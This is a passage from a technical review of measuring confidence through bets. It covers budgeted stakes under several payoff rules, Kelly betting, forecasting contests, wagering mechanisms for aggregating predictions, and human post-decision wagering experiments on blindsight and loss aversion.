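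An observer therefore has to know the payoff to interpret the size of a stake. A prompt that tells a model to spread 100 points "according to your confidence" doesn't specify a payoff, so any column of the table except perhaps the first would be a reasonable reply.

### The missing level

Halving every credence, to 0.475, 0.40, 0.325 and 0.25, lowers the number of claims the agent expects to be true from 2.9 of the four to 1.45. But its split under the square-root and logarithmic payoffs doesn't change, because the ratios between the credences stay the same. The 33 and 28 points in the last column show that the agent thinks A about 1.19 times as likely as B, but they fit credences of 0.475 and 0.40 as well as they fit 0.95 and 0.80.

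No change to the payoff rule would fix this while the agent has to spend its whole budget. If four stakes must add up to 100, the first three determine the fourth, which leaves only three free numbers from which to recover four credences. The overall level of confidence, which calibration measures, is lost. The stakes still rank the claims by confidence, and that ranking is the information that matters for discrimination.

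One remedy is to add a claim whose probability everyone knows, such as "this fair coin will land heads". Under the logarithmic payoff, the agent then puts 27.9 points on A and 14.7 on the coin. An observer can multiply the ratio of these stakes, 1.9, by the coin's probability of 0.5 to recover the agent's credence in A, 0.95. With the halved credences, the agent puts 24.4 points on A and 25.6 on the coin, and the same calculation gives 0.475. Much like the lottery in the matching-probability procedure, the coin gives the agent a known probability to compare its claims with.

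### The price of a scarce point

A different remedy is to let the agent keep points it doesn't want to stake. The quadratic fee, which makes a single bet equivalent to a Brier score, shows how this works. Without a limit, an agent that pays $s^2/2$ for a stake of $s$ chooses $2p-1$, so the four stakes are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 1.8. Suppose they may total at most 1. The best stakes are then

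$$s_i=\max(0,\;2p_i-1-\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a single number, the same for every claim, that brings the total down to the limit. To find it, take the claims that still get a stake, add up their unlimited stakes, subtract the limit and divide by the number of claims. Here that is $(0.9+0.6+0.3-1)/3$, or about 0.267, and the stakes become 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 and 0. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, use the same formula for a quite different purpose, to turn a neural network's scores into shares that can be exactly zero.

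The common amount $\tau$ is the rate at which the agent's expected payoff would rise if the budget were slightly larger, here 0.267 per unit. A stake is therefore worth making only if its last unit adds at least that much to the expected payoff. Although $\tau$ is the same for every claim, it reduces the stakes on weak claims by a larger percentage. The stake on A is 30% smaller than it would be without a limit, and the stake on C is 89% smaller.

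This payoff preserves differences between credences, whereas the logarithm preserves ratios. The stakes on A and B differ by 0.30, twice the 0.15 gap between the credences. Martins and Astudillo prove that adding the same constant to every input leaves the split unchanged, so the stakes again fail to show the overall level of confidence. If all four credences fall by 0.10, to 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the stakes are still 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 and 0. Only the price changes, from 0.267 to 0.067, and the observer can't see it.

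If the credences fall by another 0.10, to 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, the agent stakes only 0.5 on A and 0.2 on B and keeps the remaining 0.3. The observer can infer from the unspent budget that the price is zero, so the single-bet formula applies again and gives credences of 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B. For C and D, the observer learns only that the credences are at most 0.50. If the rules had forced the agent to spend its whole budget, the stakes would have been 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 and 0, the same as in the previous two cases.

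The size of the limit therefore determines what a budget reveals. In the original example, the whole budget goes on A if the limit is 0.3 or less. Claim B gets a stake once the limit passes 0.3, and C once it passes 0.9. At 1.8 the limit stops binding and the observer can also read the level, but the four claims no longer compete for the budget, so each stake is a separate bet.

An experimenter who wants claims to compete for stakes, but also wants to learn the agent's level of confidence in each, could sell points instead of limiting them. At an announced price of 0.267 per unit, with no limit, the agent would choose the same stakes as under the limit of 1. Because the observer would now know the price, they could add it back and recover confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 for the three claims with stakes.

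### One question with exclusive answers

The level problem goes away when the options are rival answers to one question. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.65 to a bridge having opened in 1932, 0.20 to 1933, 0.10 to 1934 and 0.05 to any other year. It divides 100 points among the four answers, and its bankroll becomes the stake on the right answer times the odds. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its bankroll stakes 65, 20, 10 and 5 points. Bleuler and colleagues show that this holds whatever the odds, provided the agent bets everything.

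The algebra is the same as for the four separate claims under the logarithmic payoff, where each stake is a credence divided by the sum of all the credences. For claims A to D that sum is 2.9, which the observer doesn't know. When the answers are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the sum is 1, so each stake equals the agent's credence in that answer. The expected payoff is then the expected log score of the stakes, read as probabilities, plus a term for the odds, which the agent can't influence.

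Other attitudes to risk still distort the split. At equal odds, the square-root version stakes 89, 8, 2 and 1 on the same four answers, and the linear version stakes everything on 1932. An agent that cares only about its worst case ignores its credences and sets its stakes so that every answer pays the same.

For unrelated claims, an experimenter can elicit every credence by letting the agent bet on both "true" and "false" for each claim, with a logarithmic payment on whichever side turns out right, but the claims then stop competing for points. The agent puts 23.75 points on "A is true" and 1.25 on "A is false", 20 and 5 for B, 16.25 and 8.75 for C, and 12.5 on each side of D. Every claim gets 25 points in total, so the shared budget is in effect four separate ones.

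### Bankrolls that carry over

So far the agent has added up its payments claim by claim. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its whole bankroll, so a win on one claim changes what a loss on another would cost. If it has two independent even-odds claims open at once, both with credence $p$, the best stake on each is a share

$$s=\frac{2p-1}{1+(2p-1)^2}$$

of the bankroll, by a formula that Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, give in a slightly different form. At a credence of 0.80 that is 44 points out of 100, compared with 60 for a single claim. An observer who applied the single-bet formula to the 44 would infer a credence of 0.72.

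The distortion is greater for the running example. If the agent bets on all four claims at once at even odds, the best stakes are about 81, 15, 2 and 0, with one point left in reserve. Claim A takes most of the budget, which leaves little for the others. The single-bet formula would turn B's 15 points into a credence of 0.58 and C's 2 points into 0.51, but the true credences are 0.80 and 0.65.

The reserve is tiny but never zero, because losing everything would be infinitely bad for this agent. Its size reflects the agent's overall level of confidence, but the effect can be very hard to see. With four independent claims, the best stake on each is 24.87 points if the agent's confidence in each is 0.80, and 24.99 if it is 0.90.

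The crowding affects the size of a claim's stake, but not whether it gets one. *Utility-Invariant Support Selection and Eventwise Decoupling for Simultaneous Independent Multi-Outcome Bets* (2026) proves that, when bets are independent and the bettor can hold cash, the test for staking on an outcome is the same as if its event were the only one. At even odds, claim C passes this test and D fails it, whatever else is in the batch. Under the quadratic fee with a limit, however, a high enough price can reduce C's stake to zero.

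Past luck also affects how many points an agent stakes. A Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.65 stakes 30% of its bankroll, which is 48 points after the bankroll has grown to 160 and 12 points after it has shrunk to 40. An observer should therefore compare shares of the bankroll rather than points. The share doesn't depend on past or future bets, because the logarithm of the final bankroll is a sum with one term per round, and the agent can maximise each term separately.

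Other agents have to look ahead. Suppose an agent maximises expected points at even odds, has 100 points it may stake only once, and meets claim C first. It should stake nothing on C if it expects a claim like A next, but everything if it expects one like D.

### Claims that stand or fall together

Claims in one answer often share a source or a line of reasoning, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This makes no difference when the agent adds up payments, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts are related. But it matters a great deal for a Kelly bettor. *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (2018) gives the general condition for the best stakes on simultaneous bets, and that condition includes the joint probability of every combination of outcomes.

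A bettor with a credence of 0.80 in each of two claims will stake different amounts depending on how the claims are related. If the claims are always true or false together, they amount to one bet, and the bettor splits a stake of 60 into 30 on each. If they are independent, it stakes 44 on each. If at most one can be false, the bettor can never lose both bets, so it stakes 50 on each. The single-bet formula would convert these stakes to credences of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.75, although the bettor's credence is 0.80 in every case.

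### When only the top score wins

Bets reveal even less about confidence in a contest with a single prize. Suppose two models have 100 points each and one even-odds claim left, and both give it a credence of 0.80. If the rival stakes 60 points on the claim being true, a model that stakes 59 finishes first only if the claim is false, which has a 0.2 chance. If it stakes 61, it has a 0.8 chance of finishing first. The rival has the same incentive, so both have reason to stake up to 100. If a model has 60 points and its rival has finished betting with 100, it must stake more than 40 on the last claim to finish first, whether its credence is 0.9 or 0.1.

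IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, faced this problem because certain clues let a player wager any part of their score. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014), the program estimated its chance of answering correctly and then looked for the wager that gave it the best chance of winning the game. In one practice game, it had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each. The best wager was $5 at a confidence of 45%, about $9,300 at 75%, and the full $11,000 at 85%. With the scores fixed, the wager could therefore be used as a measure of confidence.

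Near the end of a game, the best wager depended more on the scores than on Watson's confidence. In another practice game, Watson had $19,800 and its opponents had $14,300 and $13,000, with four ordinary clues left. At a confidence of 71.8%, Watson's chance of winning peaked at a wager of about $3,000, which preserved its lead. The chance rose again for wagers above $6,400 and reached a higher peak near $12,000, where a right answer would give Watson a lead its opponents couldn't overcome. Both peaks came from the scores and the clues remaining. In the final round, a leader with exactly twice the second player's score guarantees a win by wagering nothing, however sure they are of the answer.

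Watson's designers also toned down its wagers to limit risk. In the $11,000 game, where its confidence was 75%, it wagered $6,700 instead of $9,300, the best wager. They estimated that this lowered its chance of winning only from 76.6% to 76.4%. When such a large change in the stake barely affects the chance of winning, a bettor has little incentive to choose the best stake and can easily choose one out of habit or caution.

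Contests distort stated probabilities in the same way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters with credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in the same event, where the better score takes the prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 0.2 chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 would raise their estimated chance of winning to 0.8. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, which paid only the top few places.

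Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting the strictly best strategy. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can make infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each wins with probability one half plus half the difference between its score and the other's. The forecaster with a credence of 0.8 then expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.9% by reporting 0.91.

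Honest reporting is the best strategy, though by a small margin, and a lottery on a single event barely favours the better forecaster. If each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the probability that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize approaches 1 as the number of independent events grows.

### Stating a probability and a wager together

All of these bets ask one number to convey both what the agent believes and how much it wants to risk. *Self-financed wagering mechanisms* separate the two. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, have each agent submit a probability $r_i$ and a wager $m_i$. All wagers go into a pot. Once the outcome is known, each agent gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, such as one minus its Brier score, and receives

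$$m_i\left(1+s_i-\frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right)$$

Each agent's score is compared with the average score of all the agents, weighted by their wagers. An agent that beats the average makes a profit in proportion to its wager, and that profit comes from the agents below the average. Suppose one agent reports 0.80 and wagers 60 points, while another reports 0.50 and wagers 40. If the claim is true, their scores are 0.96 and 0.75, and they receive 65.04 and 34.96 points. If it is false, their scores are 0.36 and 0.75, and they receive 50.64 and 49.36 points. The payouts total 100 points in both cases. If the first agent's credence is in fact 0.80, its expected gain is 2.16 points.

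Lambert and colleagues prove seven properties:

- The pot never runs a surplus or a deficit.
- Payouts don't depend on who an agent is.
- An honest report has the highest expected payout.
- Splitting a wager over several fake accounts gains nothing.
- A change that raises one agent's expected payout never raises anyone else's.
- An honest agent never expects to lose, by its own credence.
- A larger wager magnifies an expected gain or an expected loss.

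They also prove that, among mechanisms with smooth payouts, only this family has the first five properties, if the score can vary with the total amount wagered.

The proofs assume that agents maximise expected points, choose their wagers before their reports, and would not revise their credences after seeing others' reports. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that agents who learn from one another have a slight incentive to misreport, which shrinks towards zero as each agent's share of the pot does.

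In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out another weakness of the mechanism, which is that an agent can make a guaranteed profit when others disagree. For example, if two agents wager 40 points each on reports of 0.20 and 0.80, a third that wagers 20 on a report of 0.50 gains 1.44 points whatever happens, even if it knows nothing about the claim.

An agent here also risks less than its full wager. The agent that reported 0.80 could lose at most 38.4 of its 60 points, and no agent can more than double its wager.

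The reports in this scheme give calibrated probabilities, but the wagers add little information about them. An agent that expects to beat the average should wager as much as it can, and one that doesn't should wager nothing. A fixed budget changes this if it has to cover wagers in several pots, because each further point wagered in a pot earns less. This happens because a larger wager makes the agent a larger part of the average it must beat. Suppose each of the four claims in the running example has its own pot, in which others have wagered 40 points on a report of 0.50. The best division of 100 points is then 68 on A, 32 on B and nothing on C or D.

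In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) get graded wagers without a budget by adding a quadratic fee. Each agent competes only against the average of the other agents, and its best wager is proportional to the score advantage it expects over that average. This change means the pot no longer always balances, but the operator's possible loss has a fixed limit.

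An agent's wager should depend on its expected advantage over other bettors, which can differ from its confidence. If everyone assigns a claim a probability of 0.95, an agent that does the same should wager nothing. Luo and colleagues built synthetic forecasting questions in which extra information often moves the right forecast *towards* an even spread over the outcomes. In those cases, the informed model should wager more than the others while stating less confidence. Small networks set the wagers, using each language model's internal state as input and learning from payouts. Forecasts weighted by those wagers were about as accurate as ones combined by a central system with access to all the models.

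### What scarcity is good for, and what it costs

For an ideal agent, a shared budget of 100 points can only remove information, because a proper score on each claim already makes it best to report all four credences exactly. The argument for a limited budget therefore depends on how real agents fall short of this ideal.

A model that rates claims one at a time can answer "95%" to all of them without comparing them. If it has 100 points to divide among four claims, it can't put 95 on each, and at most one claim can get more than half, so it has to consider the claims side by side. A budget also cancels some biases that affect all claims alike. For example, under the logarithmic payoff, the 18% inflation that Benoît and colleagues attributed to a taste for control would leave the split unchanged.

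A limited budget prevents a model from reporting maximum confidence in every claim, but the model can still put 25 points on each. With a linear payoff at even odds, this uniform bet halves the expected gain, which is equivalent to losing half the budget. The loss is much smaller with the other payoffs, equivalent to losing 5% of the budget with the square root and about 3% with the logarithm. The logarithmic payoff would therefore reveal the most about the model's credences but give it the least reason to compare them. The linear payoff gives it a strong reason to compare them but reveals only which claim it is most confident in.

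The main objection is that the stake on a claim depends on which other claims share its budget. The table gives the best stake on claim C in three batches of four claims, with the credence in C fixed at 0.65. In the row for the quadratic fee, the agent may leave points unspent.

| Payoff | With A, B and D | With three claims at 0.30 | With three claims at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100 | 0 |
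| Quadratic fee | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Square root | 19 | 61 | 13 |
| Logarithm | 22 | 42 | 19 |

Stakes from different batches can even rank claims in the wrong order. Under the logarithmic payoff, a claim with credence 0.80 gets 22 points in a batch with three claims at 0.95, while a claim at 0.65 gets 42 in a batch with three at 0.30. An experimenter who pooled stakes from an easy quiz and a hard one to calculate a single AUROC would underestimate the agent's discrimination. Comparing claims only within a batch avoids this. Large batches drawn at random also help, because their average credence varies less from one batch to the next.

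Neither precaution helps much when the model writes the claims itself, because it then also controls what the batch contains. If it states claim A twice in different words, the two versions together receive 49 points under the logarithmic payoff, compared with 33 for the single version. The stakes on B, C and D fall, even though the model's confidence in them has not changed.

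## Experiments in which people bet on their own decisions

In theory, a bet at fixed odds shows only whether an agent's credence is above some threshold, and that threshold depends on how the agent feels about losses. Psychologists have tested such bets on people, originally to study consciousness. In *post-decision wagering*, a person makes a decision, such as whether a faint pattern is on a screen, and then bets a small or large stake that the decision was correct. The person wins the stake if the decision was correct and loses it otherwise.

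Dienes and Seth (2009) recount in *Gambling on the unconscious* that researchers had already asked three-year-olds and rhesus monkeys to bet tokens on their answers, because neither can be relied on to understand a question about confidence. In 2007 the psychologists Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey argued that bets work better than questions for adults too. In a passage that Bownds (2007) quotes in *Objective measurement of awareness*, they write that people may underrate their confidence or keep knowledge to themselves because, without cash at stake, they have no motive to reveal it. Persaud (2009) adds in *Post-decision wagering* that people interpret words like "aware", or a rating of 8 out of 10, in different ways, whereas a bettor only has to understand how to place a bet.

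### Good decisions and poor bets

The first of the three experiments tested GY, a man who reports seeing nothing to his right because an accident damaged his visual cortex. He has *blindsight*, meaning he can often answer correctly about things he says he can't see. On each trial, he said whether a faint striped pattern was present in his blind area. He then bet either 50p or £1 on his answer, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*.

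Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that GY was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. But he bet the larger stake, £1, after only 48% of his right answers. Always betting £1 would have earned him an average of 40p per trial, compared with 20p for always betting the smaller amount. When he was aware of the pattern, he bet high much as anyone else would.

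In the second experiment, healthy participants memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR. They then learned that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were, and decided whether new strings followed them too. They bet one or two units on each decision. They were right 81% of the time, and bet two units after 45% of their right decisions and 32% of their wrong ones. Someone with these average results would have gained 0.92 units per decision, compared with 1.24 if they had always bet two. The bets only weakly distinguished right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.565.

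The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which participants draw cards from four decks, two of which make money in the long run and two of which lose it. Participants bet on each card before turning it over. They nearly always came to favour the good decks, but they usually turned over at least 30 more cards from them before they began to bet aggressively. This delay disappeared in another version, in which the researchers stopped every ten cards to ask what participants knew about the decks. The questions seem to have changed the knowledge they were supposed to measure. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* points out that they did not make participants choose the good decks any sooner.

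### From poor bets to lack of awareness

Persaud and his co-workers concluded that their participants often didn't know that they were right. For GY, the full argument runs as follows:

1. GY was right more often than chance, so information from the screen influenced his decisions.
2. He wanted to win as much money as possible.
3. Someone who wants this, and is aware that a decision is probably right, will choose the large stake.
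4. GY chose the small stake after about half of his right decisions.
5. He was therefore often unaware that his decisions were right.
6. Someone who is unaware of being right has not consciously seen the pattern.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the final step because a bet reflects a person's judgement about their own decision, not their visual experience. Someone might see a dim pattern and still doubt their answer, or feel sure of an answer without having seen anything. Seth went further and argued, in a passage Persaud quotes, that "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job" of measuring consciousness directly. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review by Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), cites a similar view from the philosopher David Rosenthal, that even after researchers have dealt with every other objection, a bet is an indirect measure of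 consciousness that closely resembles an ordinary confidence rating.

Seth's objection matters little if the aim is to measure confidence, because confidence in an answer is a judgement about one's own decision. The objections to the third step matter more here, because if they are right, a small stake need not mean low confidence.

### Caution that looks like ignorance

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher argued that people may bet low because of loss aversion. Someone who is purely guessing expects to break even whichever stake they choose, so expected earnings can't explain why guessers would bet low. If they do so because they dislike losing, mildly confident people may bet low for the same reason. A high stake is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold as with the quadratic fee. Someone who gives losses more than 2.33 times the weight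 of gains should therefore bet low even when they know they have a 70% chance of being right.

Persaud addresses worries about how people value money by comparing the same participant's bets under different conditions. GY bet high on patterns he was aware of. This shows that he was willing to risk the larger sum when he was sure, but not what he would have done with a credence of 0.7.

Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015) proved in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness* that the bets separate awareness from its absence if and only if the participant is rational, weighs gains and losses equally, and has no expectations about the next trial. A loss-averse participant bets low on some decisions despite having some awareness, and one who enjoys risk bets high without any. Even a participant who meets all three conditions has only a weak incentive to bet low on pure guesses, because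 always betting high earns as much on average.

Schurger and Sher suggested instead letting participants choose whether their payment depends on their decision or on a coin flip. This amounts to the matching-probability procedure with a single lottery, so loss aversion shouldn't affect the choice, but it shows only whether a participant's credence is above or below 0.5. Dienes and Seth later tested a version of this method.

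Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012), in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*, tested how much of the poor betting in the Iowa task comes from caution. They ran two experiments, with 16 and 20 students, who bet $25 or $50 of play money on each card. In the simpler version of the task, one deck won 80% of the time and the other three won 30% of the time. The students knew these odds but not which deck was which. Once a student had chosen the good deck six to eight times in a row, the researchers reassigned the decks, and the student had to find the good one again.

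In a separate task, the researchers told the students the probability that a deck was the good one and recorded how often they bet high. They also calculated the probability an ideal learner would have reached from the cards each student had seen. At the same probability, the students bet high much less often in the card task than when they were told the probability, so caution alone doesn't explain how they bet on the cards. In the first experiment's simpler version, they bet high every time when told that the probability was 70%, but less than 65% of the time when the ideal learner would have reached 70% from the cards.

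The researchers concluded that caution explains some of the gap, and that the rest supports the idea that people can choose well without full awareness. But the rest could also be because the students learned more slowly than the ideal learner, in which case their credences were lower and their bets were reasonable.

They also found that students who were cautious when told the probabilities were not especially cautious when they had to learn them from cards. A correction for attitude to risk based on events with known chances, like the one Offerman and colleagues proposed, would therefore have worked poorly here.

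### Could GY have been using what he saw?

Colin Clifford and colleagues raised another objection to the argument that GY's bets showed a lack of awareness. They reasoned that if the argument were right, a person who based each bet on the same sensory evidence as the decision could not produce the same results. But their model of such a person matched GY's behaviour. Persaud replied that if GY did use the same evidence for both, he used it profitably for the decision and unprofitably for the bet, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. This reply is not convincing if GY was loss-averse, since a cautious person with full access to the evidence would also pass up profitable bets.

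The statistics are also in dispute. Persaud and his co-workers used a chi-square test to check whether GY's bets were related to his accuracy. Szczepanowski argued in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) that this test does not allow for a partial relationship. A reanalysis with log-linear models, which do allow for one, suggested that GY was partly aware of being right.

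Some researchers also doubt that GY's vision is unconscious. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision and need unusually strong evidence before they say they saw something. When GY has to choose which of two time intervals contained a stimulus, he can pick the one that left the stronger impression, even if neither impression was strong enough for him to report seeing anything. If Phillips is right, GY's reluctance to say "yes" hides what he sees, in the same way that loss aversion can hide what a bettor knows.

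### How the size of the stake changes the bet

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested the effect of loss aversion directly by changing the money at stake while keeping the perceptual task the same. Thirteen participants completed 1,440 trials on each of two consecutive days. On each trial, a string of four letters flashed up, followed by a mask that made the letters hard to see. The participant said whether the string was a word and then placed a bet.

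The researchers found how long each participant needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time. They then showed the letters for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time. The small stake was always 50p, and the large one was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. Participants knew that one randomly chosen trial from each block would count for real money. This let the researchers offer fairly large stakes without paying out on thousands of bets.

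Their model comes from *signal detection theory*, which treats the evidence on each trial as a point on a line. Words tend to produce higher values than non-words, but the two ranges overlap. The participant answers "word" if the evidence is above a cut-off and "non-word" if it is below. Evidence far from the cut-off in either direction makes the answer more likely to be right, so the distance can serve as a measure of confidence. The same theory then applies a second time, to the bets:

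| Decision | Large stake | Small stake |
|---|---|---|
| Right | hit | miss |
| Wrong | false alarm | correct rejection |

A participant who bets high more readily has more hits and more false alarms. One who is better at telling right decisions from wrong ones has more hits for the same number of false alarms. The theory therefore gives separate numbers for the betting threshold and for discrimination.

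In the model, winning an amount $V$ is worth $V^r$ to the participant and losing it costs $sV^t$, where $s$ is the loss-aversion factor. With a small stake $L$ and a large stake $H$, the participant should bet high when

$$\frac{\text{probability of being right}}{\text{probability of being wrong}} > \frac{s\,(H^t-L^t)}{H^r-L^r}$$

If $r$ and $t$ are equal, the right-hand side is $s$, and loss aversion makes the participant equally cautious at £1 and £10. For larger stakes to make the participant more cautious, $t$ must be larger than $r$, so that the pain of losing grows faster with the amount than the pleasure of winning. Fleming and Dolan required this in every version of the model they fitted. Suppose $s$ is 2, $r$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.9, with amounts in pounds. The participant would then need a credence of 0.73 to bet £1 instead of 50p, and 0.82 to bet £10 instead of 50p.

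The results matched the main prediction. At all three display times, participants chose the large stake less often after correct decisions as that stake grew. Someone who measured awareness by the share of high bets would have concluded that participants saw less when more money was at risk, even though they could tell words from non-words just as well.

The model fitted the bets far better with the loss-aversion factor than without it, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The factor averaged 2.74 and ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across participants, a range the researchers describe as comparable with earlier estimates of loss aversion.

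Given these figures, GY's 48% proves little on its own. Under the signal-detection model, a person who is right 70% of the time would bet high after about 47% of right decisions and 23% of wrong ones, if they based bets and decisions on the same evidence and weighed losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains, with no curvature. The 47% is almost the same as GY's figure, even though this person has full access to the evidence. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the bets after wrong decisions as well. Fleming and Dolan similarly suggest that a signal-detection analysis of GY's bets would be more convincing than the 48%.

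### When higher stakes make bets less informative

A shift in the threshold does little harm if an experimenter only wants to know how well people can tell their right decisions from their wrong ones. The model predicted that larger stakes would move the threshold but improve this ability slightly at most. The results for the two longer display times largely matched that prediction.

For strings shown for the shortest time, however, discrimination fell from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. Discrimination here is the gap, in standard deviations, between average confidence after right decisions and after wrong ones. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width after each, AUROC fell from about 0.74 to 0.64. With £10 at stake, participants bet high on these strings less often and were worse at choosing when to bet high.

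The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. An overall test found no significant difference between display times in how the stake affected discrimination. The researchers found the fall when they tested for a steady trend across the four stakes, and again when they analysed the shortest display separately. With only 13 participants, the size of the fall is uncertain. The cause is also unclear. Large sums might have distracted people from monitoring their own performance, but that distraction would probably have made them worse at recognising words too, and they didn't get worse.

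People usually argue for using stakes on the grounds that having something to lose makes people report their confidence more carefully. If the effect is real, it limits that argument, because raising the stakes from £1 to £10 seems to have done the opposite on the hardest trials, where a good confidence signal would be most useful.

### What a choice between two stakes can measure

When the stakes are fixed, a person who bets high more often after right decisions than after wrong ones has some information about which decisions are right. This is true however loss-averse the person is. A person who never bets high may have no such information or may just be very cautious.

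The share of high bets is a poor measure of a person's confidence, and a worse one for comparing people. Ignoring curvature, someone with a loss-aversion factor of 1.94 would bet high when their credence is above 0.66, while someone with a factor of 4.53 would do so only above 0.82. Two people who both have a credence of 0.75 could therefore place opposite bets on every trial. The same person's threshold can also vary with the answer they give. Fleming and Dolan's participants bet high much more readily after answering "word" than after answering "non-word", whatever the stake.

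Instructions can also move the threshold for betting high. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, the researchers wanted enough high bets to estimate discrimination, so they told participants to bet high even on "a vague hunch". This is a sensible way to counter loss aversion, but it makes the number of high bets depend partly on how participants understood the instruction.

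None of these experiments tests a budget shared across trials. A participant in Fleming and Dolan's study could choose the large stake on every trial without having less to bet on the next. The results therefore show how people respond to risk, but not how they divide a limited budget among their claims.

Jimenez and colleagues describe a confidence task that is closer to budgeted betting, although it involves no money. The participant makes two perceptual decisions in a row and then says which is more likely to be right. This is like having a single point to bet on two claims. As with any budget that must be bet in full, a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't affect the choice, but the choice doesn't show how sure the participant is of either decision.

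## Experiments comparing wagers, ratings, scoring rules and scarce tokens in people

A cautious person may bet low despite good evidence, but this is a reason to avoid wagers only if another method does better. Several experiments have compared methods directly, usually by giving separate groups the same task and having each group express its confidence in a different way.

### Sweets, cards and imaginary euros

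Dienes and Seth gave 100 students at the University of Sussex the letter-string task from Persaud's second experiment, with 60 new strings to judge. After each judgement, 40 of them bet one or two sweets on being right, and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The other 30 did *no-loss gambling*, a matching-probability task with just one lottery. These students shuffled two cards, one of which won a sweet, and chose whether winning a sweet would depend on their card or on their judgement being right.

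| Method | Share of low-confidence choices | Extra accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Say "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Choose card or judgement | 28% | 17 points |

The last column gives the difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence judgements. The first two groups could differ only by chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them rules out an advantage for betting of more than 2 points. The group averages imply AUROCs of roughly 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58, so all three signals were weak. Larger stakes don't seem to help, since Persaud and his co-workers found a gap of only 8 points when people bet £1 or £2.

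The methods differed most in how often people expressed confidence. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains should bet the second sweet only if their credence is above 0.67, but should prefer their judgement to the card at any credence above 0.5. To measure caution separately, Dienes and Seth asked some of the students how much they would pay for lottery tickets. Among 30 bettors, the bets of more cautious people separated right from wrong judgements less well, with a correlation of 0.52. The researchers found no significant correlation of this kind for the other two methods.

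*Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) used four-point scales instead of two options. Thirty-six people in Belgium and Denmark identified shapes that appeared for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Twelve rated how clearly they had seen the shape, twelve rated their confidence in the answer, and twelve bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money.

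When people gave the lowest clarity rating, they were right 27.9% of the time, close to chance, compared with 36.6% for the lowest confidence rating and 42.0% for the smallest bet, €5. People who bet €5 therefore often knew more than their bet suggested. However, a step up the betting scale predicted accuracy about as well as a step up the confidence scale. Each step multiplied the odds of being right by 3.9 for bets, 3.8 for confidence ratings and 6.3 for clarity ratings. This favours clarity ratings for research on visual awareness, but they have no obvious equivalent for a general-knowledge question.

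Bettors in Sandberg and colleagues' study rarely chose €10 or €15, as theory predicts. The payoff had no fee that rose with the stake, so even a loss-averse bettor had little reason to choose an amount between the smallest and largest.

### Testing the quadratic score as a stake

A quadratic fee gives people a reason to choose intermediate stakes and, in theory, makes a stake equivalent to a probability scored with the Brier score. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2014) tested how people respond to such stakes. In the experiment, 113 students in Paris each completed 100 trials in which they saw two circles of dots for 700 milliseconds and said which contained more. One group then rated its confidence from 0 to 100, with no payment for accurate ratings. A second group used matching probabilities with a prize of 10 cents.

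The third group chose from a menu of lettered payment pairs. Option A paid 10 cents for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and option K paid 7.5 cents either way. The options in between followed the quadratic score in probability steps of 0.05. The instructions didn't mention probabilities, so participants had to work out which pair suited their confidence.

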